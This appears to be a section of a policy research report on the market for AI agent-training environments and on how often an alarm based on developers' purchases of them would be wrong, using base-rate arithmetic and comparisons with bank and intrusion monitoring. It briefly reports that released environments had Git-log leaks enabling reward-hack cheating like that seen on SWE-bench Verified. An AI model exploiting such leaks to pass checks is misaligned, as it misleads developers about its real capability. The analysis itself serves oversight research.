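Other developers also build at least some of their own tasks. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes tasks made from public APIs, files and GitHub repositories, along with some industrial data. *QUEST* (2026), from a group at Ohio State University, presents research agents trained entirely on synthetic tasks. For *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), researchers generated 105 command-line tasks at about $1.08 each, excluding evaluation. The cheapest tasks in Barber and Denain's usual price range cost about 185 times as much. A DeepSeek model solved 54 of the 105 generated tasks, and most of those 54 had a measured depth of at least 40 turns.

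The phone maker Xiaomi's training run shows why a developer with a modest budget would avoid buying all its training tasks. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), reinforcement learning for the larger of its two models cost $2.6 million in computing. Each training step used 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. If all of them had been agent tasks bought from a vendor at the usual prices, they would have cost between $314,000 and $3.1 million, although Xiaomi could have reused them in later steps.

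Xiaomi also released environments for coding, general work, visual tasks and cybersecurity, which other developers can train on for free. But CMLKevin and Sun (2026) report in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* that two-thirds of the released environments had leaks in their Git logs, the records of past changes to the code, which allows the kind of cheating seen on SWE-bench Verified. A vendor that reliably removes such leaks therefore offers something worth buying, even for a developer with thousands of free tasks.

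These reports probably understate buying. The developers who publish them give their models away and have reason to describe methods that other people can copy, and a report about a pipeline needn't list every supplier. DeepSeek itself appears interested in buying data. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes an app founder who asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends. The friend advised him to give up making products and sell data. The founder's company was already profitable, but the prices DeepSeek and other model developers were offering still tempted him.

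### Chinese purchases and the $500 million

Forbes reported on 5 August 2026 that the six largest Chinese labs pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, Forbes got this figure from two data-labelling entrepreneurs, who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

As EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) points out, the total covers data labelling broadly, and Forbes gave no separate amount for environments. The six labs would be paying $50 million a year for environments if these made up a tenth of the spending, and $250 million if they made up half. Either share is possible, and the total doesn't show how many of the six buy environments at all.

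A Chinese estimate is also hard to reconcile with the $500 million figure. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's whole budget for core high-end data at 1–2 billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. The two estimates may cover different things, since ordinary labelling wouldn't count as high-end data. But if both are right, a large part of the $500 million probably goes on labels and written answers, leaving much less for environments.

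Evidence about individual deals is somewhat better. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, reviewed data indicating that Mercor, a large American vendor, sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. It named nine vendors in connection with Chinese labs, but their work varied and some may not have sold environments. Kourabi and Patel believe that another vendor, Surge, sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that its environments contributed greatly to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, repeats this belief to argue for restricting such sales, but offers no further evidence for it.

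Roko's Basilisk also reports that Tencent wanted training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Two of those subjects overlap with traits on the Sanders and Casar list, so a monitor who checked the subject matter of orders would notice Tencent's. Mercor gets only about 2% of its revenue from Chinese labs, while AfterQuery, a younger vendor, gets at least $50 million a year in recurring revenue from Chinese customers.

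Chinese labs can also buy elsewhere. *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* (Palazzolo) describes Appen, an Australian firm. CMLKevin and Sun write that domestic vendors supply environments to China's frontier labs. The domestic industry is young. Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, found "almost no data industry" (quoted by Dagher). According to bayesiansapien's (2026) notes on Lambert's account, the quality was relatively poor and labs tended to build their own environments. By autumn, investors were reportedly discussing a $2.5 billion valuation for UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old.

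Quality may not have improved as quickly as valuations. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through several layers of subcontractors until the price per item was between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The first 5% of the data was carefully labelled and the rest was padding. Buyers have responded by training models with and without each vendor's data and blacklisting vendors whose data don't help. Ordinary orders in this market pass through several intermediaries, so an intermediary between buyer and maker is weak evidence of concealment.

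Product plans account for most of this demand. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) examined six developers in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* and found that all except MiniMax were hiring for coding or coding agents. Z.ai, for example, earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on customers' own computers, and it advertises for people to sell to state-owned enterprises and large corporations. Such customers would want models that can use office software.

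MiniMax earns most of its money from consumer products such as a companion app, but it evidently also trains its models to repair code, whether or not it is hiring for that purpose. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a score of 69.4% on SWE-bench Verified for the company's M2 model, only a few points below DeepSeek's own. A monitor who judged orders by comparing them with a buyer's main business could easily be wrong about a developer like this, because an order for coding environments might look out of place.

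### Product companies, small developers and evaluators

Cursor and Windsurf sell coding software, which is more useful when its agent repairs code better. Kourabi and Patel say both companies have trained competitive models on selected data from their own users, and Cursor also builds environments. This doesn't show what either company buys from vendors. Companies that own other software, such as Salesforce or Slack, can help build environments around their own products because they know the details better than a lab does, so a lab might partner with them instead of buying environments.

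Newer, smaller labs also buy environments. A researcher at one told Barber and Denain about contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, enough for several hundred mid-priced tasks. These labs usually want a general model that can compete on coding and office work, and buying lets them start before they have a large data team. One founder said the big data vendors appeal because "they have the guys". Nobody has published a count of how many small labs buy environments and how many rely on free ones.

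Vendors also buy from one another, and evaluators need much of the same material. According to Dagher, Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days each building simulated firms, with internal files and working software, for one recent set of tests. Independent evaluators may order similar material, but the public evidence is mainly the vendor employee's remark that requests for benchmarks are much rarer than requests for reinforcement learning. Some of the benchmark requests presumably come from labs testing their own models.

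In a September 2026 guide, Mercor describes training an open Qwen model on 1,928 tasks. The model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the usual prices, the training set would have cost about $390,000 to $3.9 million, the size of an ordinary one-quarter contract. A vendor that trains models to demonstrate its own products should probably count as an innocent user of agent-training environments too.

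### Contracts and vendors in late 2026

Chinese orders can be as large as the six- or seven-figure quarterly contracts that Barber and Denain heard about. Huxiu reports that recordings of user behaviour sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, so 10,000 would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or about $1.4 million to $4.3 million. A complete record of office work across several tools can cost around 10,000 yuan.

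Demands for exclusivity are also ordinary, because a rival with the same tasks could train the same skills. Buyers who pay the four- to fivefold premium also have a reason to keep quiet about what they bought, so a confidentiality clause is poor evidence that a developer is hiding a breach.

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments. Most had fewer than 20 employees and focused on one to three customers. If each company had three customers, there would be only about 105 vendor-customer pairs, more than a dozen of them involving Anthropic. The number of separate buyers is therefore probably in the tens, not counting developers who get environments only from the large data firms. With so few buyers, a handful of unknown ones could noticeably change any estimate of how common purchases are.

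Much of the money goes to larger companies that sell several kinds of data. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American firms hold more than 75% of the market. Scale's revenue was more than $1.4 billion in 2024, and Huxiu cites a Forbes figure of about $1.2 billion for Surge that year. Like the spending totals, these revenues include both environments and older services such as labelling.

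In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications. Mercor was already a customer. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that the companies didn't disclose the price. Mercor's network of more than 5 million experts can write tasks and verifiers, while Deeptune provides the software in which a model attempts the tasks. A developer that once needed two suppliers can now use one, and the invoice may also cover ordinary written answers.

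Investors expect the market to grow. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* reports that AfterQuery's valuation rose from $300 million in April to $3.2 billion in September. Mercor was in early talks in July about a valuation of around $20 billion, twice its value the previous October. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and win more customers there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

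The Chinese business is lawful but increasingly embarrassing. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two competitors, Scale and Micro1, have attacked Mercor over it. Mercor's chief executive rejects the accusation that the company helps customers copy American models. The competitors have an obvious interest in the dispute, but the publicity could lead buyers to order more discreetly even if they aren't breaking any rule.

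### Does nearly every developer buy this?

Nearly every developer of a general chatbot or coding assistant probably trains on tool-use data, because its product has to call functions correctly. It is less certain that nearly all of them buy it, since the xLAM and Toucan datasets are free and a developer can generate more with an existing model. But even if only half of developers buy tool-use data, an order for it is so easy to explain that it reveals almost nothing.

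Nearly all developers of leading general models also train in coding environments. DeepSeek and Xiaomi document this, and Wu and colleagues' job advertisements suggest that others do it too. Purchases are common among the large American labs, and there is reasonable evidence that Alibaba has made one. The share of smaller developers that buy coding environments could be well under half, because GitHub provides so much raw material. A false-alarm estimate should therefore distinguish between developers that use coding environments and those that would appear in a vendor's records.

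The claim is weakest for office tasks that take a person several hours. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in office work of all lengths. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a vendor that simulates whole firms, with support tickets, email and chat, so that agents can practise working for hours or days. The vendor's investors include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but a personal investment doesn't show that the investor's employer is a customer.

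Most leading American labs probably buy some long office tasks, since they sell agents for that kind of work. There is too little public evidence to say that nearly every other developer does too. DeepSeek's 4,417 general tasks made up only 5% of its 2025 collection, and one of them, planning a trip to Hangzhou, is a difficult puzzle that might take a careful traveller an evening. If 30 developers buy coding environments, anywhere from five to 25 of them might also buy week-long office tasks. Vendors could count these buyers from their sales records, but they haven't published the number.

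## How often would an alarm based on purchases be wrong?

The missing sales counts matter because an alarm means little if most honest developers also set it off. Nobody has measured how many would, but we can calculate how few it would have to be for the alarm to be useful. The numbers about AI developers in the examples below are only illustrative.

### An alarm about 200 developers

Suppose that a country has a tools-only rule, with exemptions for narrow agents and licences for some general ones. Two hundred developers buy training material there, and two of them are secretly training agents that the rule forbids. A monitor flags every developer that orders a resettable sandbox with a verifier. This catches 90% of the violators. It also catches 80% of the innocent developers, who want the material for benchmarks or for products that the rule allows. On average, the result would be:

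| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed violators | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Innocent developers | 158.4 | 39.6 | 198 |
| Total | 160.2 | 39.8 | 200 |

No monitor can flag 1.8 developers, of course. The decimals are averages, as if the same year happened many times over. Four rates come out of the table:

- The *detection rate* is the share of violators that the monitor flags: 1.8 ÷ 2, or 90%.
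- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent developers that the monitor flags: 158.4 ÷ 198, or 80%.
- The *base rate* is the share of all developers that are violators: 2 ÷ 200, or 1%.
- The *precision* is the share of flagged developers that are violators: 1.8 ÷ 160.2, or about 1.1%.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that most alarms are right. If a monitor refined the alarm until it flagged only 10% of innocent developers, it would still flag about 20 of them and at most two violators. Precision would be about 8%, rather than the 90% the monitor might expect.

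This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a 2000 paper about detecting computer break-ins, Axelsson explains it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

### How strong the evidence would have to be

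Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Before any alarm, the odds that a given developer is a violator are 2 to 198, or 1 to 99. With a false-alarm rate of 80%, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, so an alarm changes the odds to 1.125 to 99. This raises the monitor's estimate of the chance that the developer is a violator from 1% to 1.1%.

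For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, the likelihood ratio has to be 99. If the monitor still catches 90% of violators, it can wrongly flag only about 0.9% of innocent developers, or fewer than two out of 198.

| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Innocent developers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 158 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 99 | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9 | 20 | 8.3% |
| 5% | 18 | 10 | 15% |
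| 0.9% | 99 | 1.8 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 0.2 | 90% |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, catching every violator would raise the alarm's precision only from 8.3% to 9.2%. Halving the false alarms would nearly double it. No single feature of an order, such as a verifier or a copied website, seems able to reach a likelihood ratio of 99 when so many honest developers have a reason to buy the same thing.

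A developer that sets off no alarm is almost certainly innocent, but mainly because few developers are violators in the first place. With the 80% alarm, the chance that an unflagged developer is a violator falls only from 1% to 0.5%.

The assumption of two violators matters as much as the quality of the alarm. The next table shows the precision for other numbers of violators, still with 200 developers and a detection rate of 90%.

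| Violators among 200 | 80% false-alarm rate | 10% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 4% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 8% | 48% |
| 10 | 6% | 32% | 83% |
| 20 | 11% | 50% | 91% |

The real market may also have fewer than 200 buyers, since the separate buyers of environments probably number in the tens. With 40 buyers and still two violators, the base rate would be 5%, and a likelihood ratio of 19 would give even odds. But there is no particular reason to think a smaller market would still have two violators.

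### The same problem in computer security

Axelsson's own example has a far lower base rate. A small office network with a couple of dozen users might produce a million log records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day and each affects ten records, only 2 in 100,000 records relate to an intrusion.

Suppose a detector spots every intrusion and falsely flags one innocent record in 100,000. A third of its alarms would still be false. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 42% would be false. If it falsely flagged one innocent record in 1,000, about 98% of its alarms would be false, even with perfect detection. When Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests, some detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to the rate needed in the example.

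Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained and that people in the field still had no clear idea what counts as a low false-alarm rate. That depends on the base rate. For an alarm to have even odds of being right, Axelsson's network needs a likelihood ratio of about 50,000, around 500 times what the monitor of 200 developers needs. An AI regulator could therefore do well with an alarm that would be wrong too often to be useful on a computer network.

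### Counting orders instead of buyers

The arithmetic gets worse if the monitor judges each order separately. Suppose each of the 200 developers places 50 orders a year, and an innocent order has a 1% chance of setting off the alarm. If the orders are independent, the chance that an innocent developer sets it off at least once in the year is:

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

The monitor would flag about 78 innocent developers. If each violator hides one forbidden order among its 50, only two of the 10,000 orders are forbidden, and fewer than 2% of the flagged orders will be forbidden ones. By contrast, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per *developer*, 48% of the flagged developers would be violators. To reduce the yearly false-alarm rate per developer to 0.9%, the monitor would have to flag no more than about one innocent order in 5,500.

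An alarm based on single orders would also wrongly flag large buyers most often. On the same assumptions, a developer with five orders a year has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and one with 200 orders has an 87% chance. The chance depends on what counts as an order, too. A vendor that billed the same products as four quarterly contracts instead of 50 deliveries would cut its customer's chance from 39% to 4%.

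Real orders aren't independent, so 39% is close to the worst case. A company that sells a coding agent might set off the alarm with every purchase, while a translation company might never set it off. If all the false alarms came from the same 1% of developers, the monitor would repeatedly flag the same two innocent developers and could clear them after a single inquiry.

The monitor could avoid much of the trouble by judging a year's purchases together. *TRACK* (2026) tests detectors that do something similar with bank accounts, keeping each detector's settings fixed while innocent accounts have more ordinary activity. Detectors that picked out the most telling transactions kept a low false-alarm rate as the activity grew. Detectors that averaged over all the transactions were more erratic, and averaging can also dilute the few transactions that matter. It could likewise hide one order for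 week-long office tasks among 49 orders for labelled text.

### Before and after a rule

Until a tools-only rule is in force, every alarm about a concealed breach will be false. The 80% false-alarm rate is meant to resemble the first months of a rule, when most developers are still buying what they bought before. A strict rule could lower the rate, because honest developers would stop placing orders they had no lawful use for.

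How far purchases would fall is a guess. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers an international agreement that would outlaw much of this research, possibly with prison sentences. His informal estimate is that effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it is about research and not purchases. Still, it is useful for an illustration. If the share of innocent developers that buy the suspicious material fell from 80% to a tenth or a hundredth of that, the same alarm would perform like this:

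| Innocent developers still buying | Innocent developers flagged | Precision if 90% of violators are flagged | Precision if 30% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 158 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 8% | 16 | 10% | 4% |
| 0.8% | 1.6 | 53% | 27% |

By the bottom row, the alarm has gone from almost worthless to a good reason to ask questions, although the sandbox and the verifier are unchanged. The last column accounts for violators also reacting to the rule. A developer that faces prison for buying a simulated company will probably build one itself or use free environments. When the monitor catches fewer violators, they make up a smaller share of the monitor's list.

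The exemptions would matter at least as much as the penalties. If the rule allowed every narrow agent, makers of bookkeeping and customer-service software would keep buying, and the top row might still describe the monitor's situation. Exemptions do less damage if developers have to register for them, because the monitor can then set aside orders that match a registered product.

The base rate among vendors' customers also depends on who is likely to cheat. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies that generally obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. The established companies are the most likely to appear in vendors' sales records, because a state project could use its own programmers or a front company, and an academic could download Xiaomi's environments for free. So there might be several violators in the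 world but none among the vendors' 200 customers.

### The same alarm with a different target

Any statement about how often an alarm is wrong depends on which of the three targets the monitor has chosen. Suppose that 170 of the 200 developers train some kind of agent, that 40 of them train long-horizon general agents, mostly under licence, and that only the original two are breaking the rule. If the monitor flags 90% of each group, the same list of about 160 developers is excellent for one purpose and terrible for another:

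| Target | True cases among 200 | True cases on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent training | 170 | 153 | 96% |
| Training of long-horizon general agents | 40 | 36 | 22% |
| Concealed breach of the rule | 2 | 1.8 | 1% |

A vendor of monitoring software could truthfully advertise that 96% of its alarms identify a developer that trains agents, but a regulator who treated an alarm as evidence of cheating would be wrong about 99 times in 100. The 96% is also not much better than picking developers at random, because 85% of those in the example train agents.

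### Too few violators to learn from

The error rates used so far are assumptions. Measuring them would be difficult even with full access to vendors' records, because there would be so few true cases. Suppose the monitor later learns that there were two violators and that the alarm caught both. An alarm that catches only 22% of violators would still catch both about one time in twenty, so this result would barely narrow down the detection rate. To be reasonably confident that the rate was at least 90%, the monitor would need to see the alarm catch about 29 violators in a row.

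Innocent developers are more plentiful, but 198 are too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. Even if the monitor flagged none of them all year, the true rate could still be 1.5%. The monitor would need about 330 innocent developers with no false alarms to show with the usual 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.9%. It would also have to know that they were innocent, which is difficult because a concealed violator that escaped the alarm would look just like the rest.

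Testers could create artificial true cases by placing disguised orders. Lincoln Laboratory did something similar when it tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by inserting attacks into simulated network traffic and counting how many the detectors found. Detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were of a previously unknown type. False alarms didn't rise to match, but Axelsson suspected this was because the ordinary traffic had stayed the same between training and testing. Disguised orders would have both weaknesses, because they would show only how well the alarm caught tricks the testers had thought of, in a market that might be different a year later.

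### What happened when banks tried it

Bank transaction monitoring is the closest thing to a large real-world trial of such an alarm. American banks use software to flag unusual activity, and their staff review the alerts. If something still looks wrong, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the US Treasury, which police and prosecutors can search.

Most bank alerts don't lead to a report. For *Getting to Effectiveness*, the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports, or roughly one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Together, these rates imply roughly one follow-up for every 625 alerts, though the 4% is a median from only some of the banks. Napier AI, a company that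 sells compliance software, cites figures from Congress's auditors for one large community bank, which reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports.

These figures are closer to precision than to the false-alarm rate in the 200-developer example, but they measure how often a report drew someone's interest, not how often it identified a guilty customer. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many customers were innocent or which reports were correct. Official data from Italy come a little closer to measuring real outcomes. Nazzari and Aziani (2025), in *From (Possible) Detection to Action*, found that between 2009 and 2021 one report in 99 led to a new criminal investigation, and one in 16 contributed to a case that was already open.

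About 88% of the new proceedings in Italy concerned crimes other than money laundering, such as fraud, loansharking and tax evasion, so only around one report in 800 prompted a new money laundering case. Whether the other cases were false alarms depends on what the reports were meant to detect. An inquiry into a developer's orders might also turn up something the monitor wasn't looking for, such as a breach of export rules.

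The banks' complaint that their reports are mostly useless may be exaggerated, because reporting is expensive and they want to do less of it. Investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so counting follow-up inquiries understates how useful the reports are. GAO, which audits government programmes for Congress, reported in 2020 that law enforcement agencies had reviewed at least 60% of suspicious activity reports. It also estimated from a survey of six federal agencies that 72% of staff who conducted investigations had used reports that banks file under the same law.

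Tax investigators also value suspicious activity reports. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *Bank Secrecy Act filings used in most IRS-CI financial crime investigations* (2026), nearly 80% of the IRS's criminal investigations in the previous year had a main subject linked to such a report. Very few reports may still lead to a case, because there are vastly more reports than cases. The 80% also isn't a detection rate, because it leaves out criminals whom nobody investigated, and some of the investigations may have begun with the report.

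There has been little measurement since. The House Financial Services Committee wrote in a 2026 letter that institutions filed about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in 2025, but it still used the lobby group's 2017 figure of 4% for the share that led to follow-up. According to GAO, this is partly because investigators combine many sources and can't easily say what a single report contributed. A regulator of AI developers would be wise to record the outcome of each alarm from the start.

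### Who decides how many alarms there are

Banks have reasons to set their alarms too sensitively. Speaking for the same lobby group, Court (2026) told Congress in *Testimony of John Court* that banks report too much because they face penalties for accidental omissions. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Are Higher Suspicious Transaction Report Volumes Associated with More Future Money-Laundering Convictions?*, describe a more formal version of this argument, a 2011 model by Takáts in which large fines for missed reports lead banks to "cry wolf" and bury the useful reports under worthless ones.

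Their own study compared countries in the European Union. Those with more reports had more money-laundering convictions in later years, but the link became weak and statistically insignificant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries and for trends they shared. This suggests that a vendor fined for every suspicious order it failed to report would send the regulator many more reports without necessarily helping it find more violators. It doesn't prove that the extra reports were useless, since many things have to happen between a report and a conviction.

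U.S. Bank made the opposite mistake, in effect setting its alert threshold to suit the size of its staff. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank for capping the number of alerts instead of paying for enough people to investigate them. The U.S. Department of Justice says that the bank had only 32 investigators when its assets exceeded $340 billion, and that employees knew from internal tests that it was missing large numbers of suspicious transactions.

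Better methods can make the trade-off less severe. According to the review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a machine-learning model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB reduced manual reviews by 51% and detected 80% of suspicious cases. Whether that result is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed 20% would cause.

A quick check by a person also seems to remove most of the obvious mistakes before anybody starts a full investigation. The law firm Sidley (2020) reports that FinCEN has used the lobby group's finding that 42% of the alerts banks turned into cases ended in a report. The figure for all alerts was about 4%.

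### Where the comparison with banks fails

The biggest difference is scale. A bank can't talk at length with every customer who triggers an alert, but a regulator could probably talk at length with every flagged AI developer. Even the 80% alarm, which performs very badly, produces only about 160 names a year. A team of 32 investigators, which was far too few for U.S. Bank, could give each name about nine working weeks of one investigator's time.

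Developers are also easier to question than bank customers. A company that bought 300 bookkeeping tasks can show an inspector the bookkeeping product, whereas banks have to keep their reports confidential. But the inspector would be asking about purchases that companies hide from their competitors, and a leak could be expensive.

In other ways the AI monitor would be at a disadvantage. It would start with no confirmed cases to learn from, while banks and police have decades of convictions. Money launderers usually need a bank at some point, but a developer with good programmers can build its own tasks without a vendor. Honest and dishonest developers may also order the same tasks from the same catalogue, whereas honest bank customers mostly don't do the same things as launderers, even though many of them set off alerts.

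### When a weak alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having if mistakes are cheap. Let *p* be the chance that a developer is a violator, *M* the cost of missing a violation and *N* the cost of a needless inquiry. If an inquiry always uncovers the truth, the monitor should open one when:

p × M > (1 − p) × N

In terms of odds, this means opening an inquiry when *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is greater than *N* ÷ *M*. If a needless inquiry costs $50,000 and a missed violation costs $10 million, the threshold is 1 to 200. With the refined alarm and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the odds of a violation are 1 to 11 for a flagged developer and 1 to 891 for an unflagged one, so the monitor should open an inquiry only into the flagged developer.

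The cruder 80% alarm is useless at these prices because it doesn't change whom the monitor should investigate. The odds are 1 to 88 for flagged developers and 1 to 198 for unflagged ones. Both are above the threshold, so the monitor should investigate everyone.

The best policy depends on the cost of a missed violation. The next table adds a strict alarm that flags only 1% of innocent developers but catches 40% of violators. Each figure is the expected yearly cost of needless inquiries and missed violations combined.

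| Policy | A miss costs $250,000 | A miss costs $10 million | A miss costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate nobody | $0.5 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Use the strict alarm | **$0.4 million** | $12.1 million | $120.1 million |
| Use the 10% alarm | $1.0 million | **$3.0 million** | $21.0 million |
| Investigate everybody | $9.9 million | $9.9 million | **$9.9 million** |

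The strict alarm has much the higher precision of the two, about 29%, but it is the better choice only when a miss does little harm. Someone who thinks a hidden agent project could end in disaster will put the cost of a miss well above $100 million and should want to inspect every developer instead of relying on an alarm. People who think the rule mostly guards against imaginary dangers will want very few inquiries. Better data on purchases wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how great the danger is.

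Computer-security researchers have the same difficulty putting numbers into such formulas. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts the running costs of a detector and the damage from missed attacks, and notes that the calculation may require estimating how common unknown attacks are.

There are also options between investigating and doing nothing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies that set a waiting time before the defender responds, because acting on every signal is expensive when hackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. Waiting is riskier on a computer network, where an intruder can do harm within minutes, than with a developer that may need months to train a model on what it has bought. Scher similarly suggests that lie detectors, though unreliable, could prompt a closer look.

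Even if security staff had time to check every alarm, Axelsson argues, they would learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to draw on, but research on operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. With the 80% alarm, each of the 32 investigators would investigate five developers a year and encounter a violator, on average, about once in 18 years.

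## Do several features together separate the two kinds better?

An investigator who meets one violator in 18 years needs a better test, and combining features is one way to build it. Suppose that 90% of concealed violators and 30% of innocent developers order a resettable sandbox, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that the same percentages order verifiers, and the same again order tasks that take a person at least a day. If the three features are independent, 72.9% of violators and 2.7% of innocent developers have all of them, for a combined likelihood ratio of 27. If 2 of 200 developers are violators, a developer with all three features has about a 21% chance of being one, compared with 1% for a developer picked at random. Five independent features of this strength would give a ratio of 243, far more than the 99 the monitor needs for even odds.

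Independence requires that, among innocent developers, those with a sandbox are no more likely than the rest to have a verifier, and that the same holds among violators. Real products don't meet this condition. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated computer-parts retailer made by the vendor Surge. The retailer's records, its 23 tools, the tasks and the scoring rubrics all come in one software container. Barber and Denain also found that vendors often build and sell environments and tasks together. If every vendor did so and every task was long, the 30% of innocent developers who ordered a sandbox would have all three features. The combined ratio would still be 3, and the chance of a violation only 2.9%.

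To allow for overlap, the monitor has to ask what each feature adds once it knows about the others:

combined ratio = ratio for sandbox × ratio for verifier, given a sandbox × ratio for long tasks, given both

If 95% of violators with a sandbox also have a verifier, and 90% of innocent developers with a sandbox do, the verifier multiplies the odds of a violation by only 1.06. If long tasks appear in 80% of orders from violators with both features and 40% of orders from innocent developers with both, they double the odds. The combined likelihood ratio for all three features is about 6.3, and the chance of a violation is 6%.

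### Looking at a buyer's whole pattern

The features of a single order overlap because they are sold together. A monitor who could see a year of purchases might find features that overlap less.

**Breadth across unrelated occupations** is a promising feature because agents often learn skills that work only in the environments they were trained in. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models in one of five environments, then tested them in all five. Training in a simulated web shop raised one model's score there by 72.6 points, but raised its average score in the other four by only 6.3. A larger model trained in a simple grid world scored 3.2 points lower elsewhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also reports that such training often lowers performance outside the training domain. Xi and colleagues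 got better overall results by mixing environments, so the maker of a general agent has good reason to buy tasks from accountants, recruiters and nurses.

The usual innocent explanation for such a purchase is that the lab is training a general chatbot. Kourabi and Patel report that labs are spending more on fields such as photography, music and design because they want variety. If a lab hired accountants, the monitor would have to check whether they wrote questions and answers or whole jobs for a model to carry out.

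An order for training data from a single domain is also poor evidence that the resulting agent will be useful only in that domain. After training on 1,000 customer-support tasks from the computer-parts retailer, a large open model passed 36.8% of new tasks there, up from 25.4%. It also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside tests of tool use. Surge profits if customers believe that its environments teach general skills, but the result is plausible because the model was far larger than those Xi and colleagues used, and the retailer was much more like real work than a grid world.

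**Tasks that span several applications** suggest autonomy because the agent has to carry the work from one program to the next. With an assistant built into a spreadsheet, the user does that. In a later experiment, described in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 363 office tasks that often combined tools such as a browser, a spreadsheet, a file system and a calendar. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool calls. None of the tasks involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

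That was one training run with no comparison group of single-application tasks, so the combination of applications may not have caused the gain. Many ordinary products also work across applications. For example, an assistant that schedules meetings has to read mail and write to a calendar.

**AI-research tasks**, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, have fewer ordinary uses. The main innocent buyers are probably companies whose coding agents serve machine-learning engineers, and evaluators who want to know whether models can automate research. But vendors may see few orders from the developers that matter most. According to Barber and Denain, labs have their own expertise in AI research and therefore a reason to build these tasks themselves. The goal of automating research is also sometimes public. OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, according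 to Kourabi and Patel.

**Capacity to run thousands of sandboxes at once** suggests large-scale training. Kourabi and Patel say the infrastructure behind the Kimi models can run more than 10,000. But the customer might be testing software or generating data, and a cloud provider is more likely than a task vendor to see this capacity. A small project also doesn't need it, since 100 sandboxes could get through eight one-hour attempts at each of the 363 office tasks in about 29 hours.

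**Repeat orders aimed at a model's failures** are a sign that someone is improving a model over time. Mehta and colleagues recommend building tasks that models fail, training on them, and studying the new attempts to design the next tasks. Companies also improve chatbots this way, which makes the sign less useful to a monitor. Some repeat orders may only replace bad tasks. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and that a check of 138 of its tasks found substantial problems in 59.4%.

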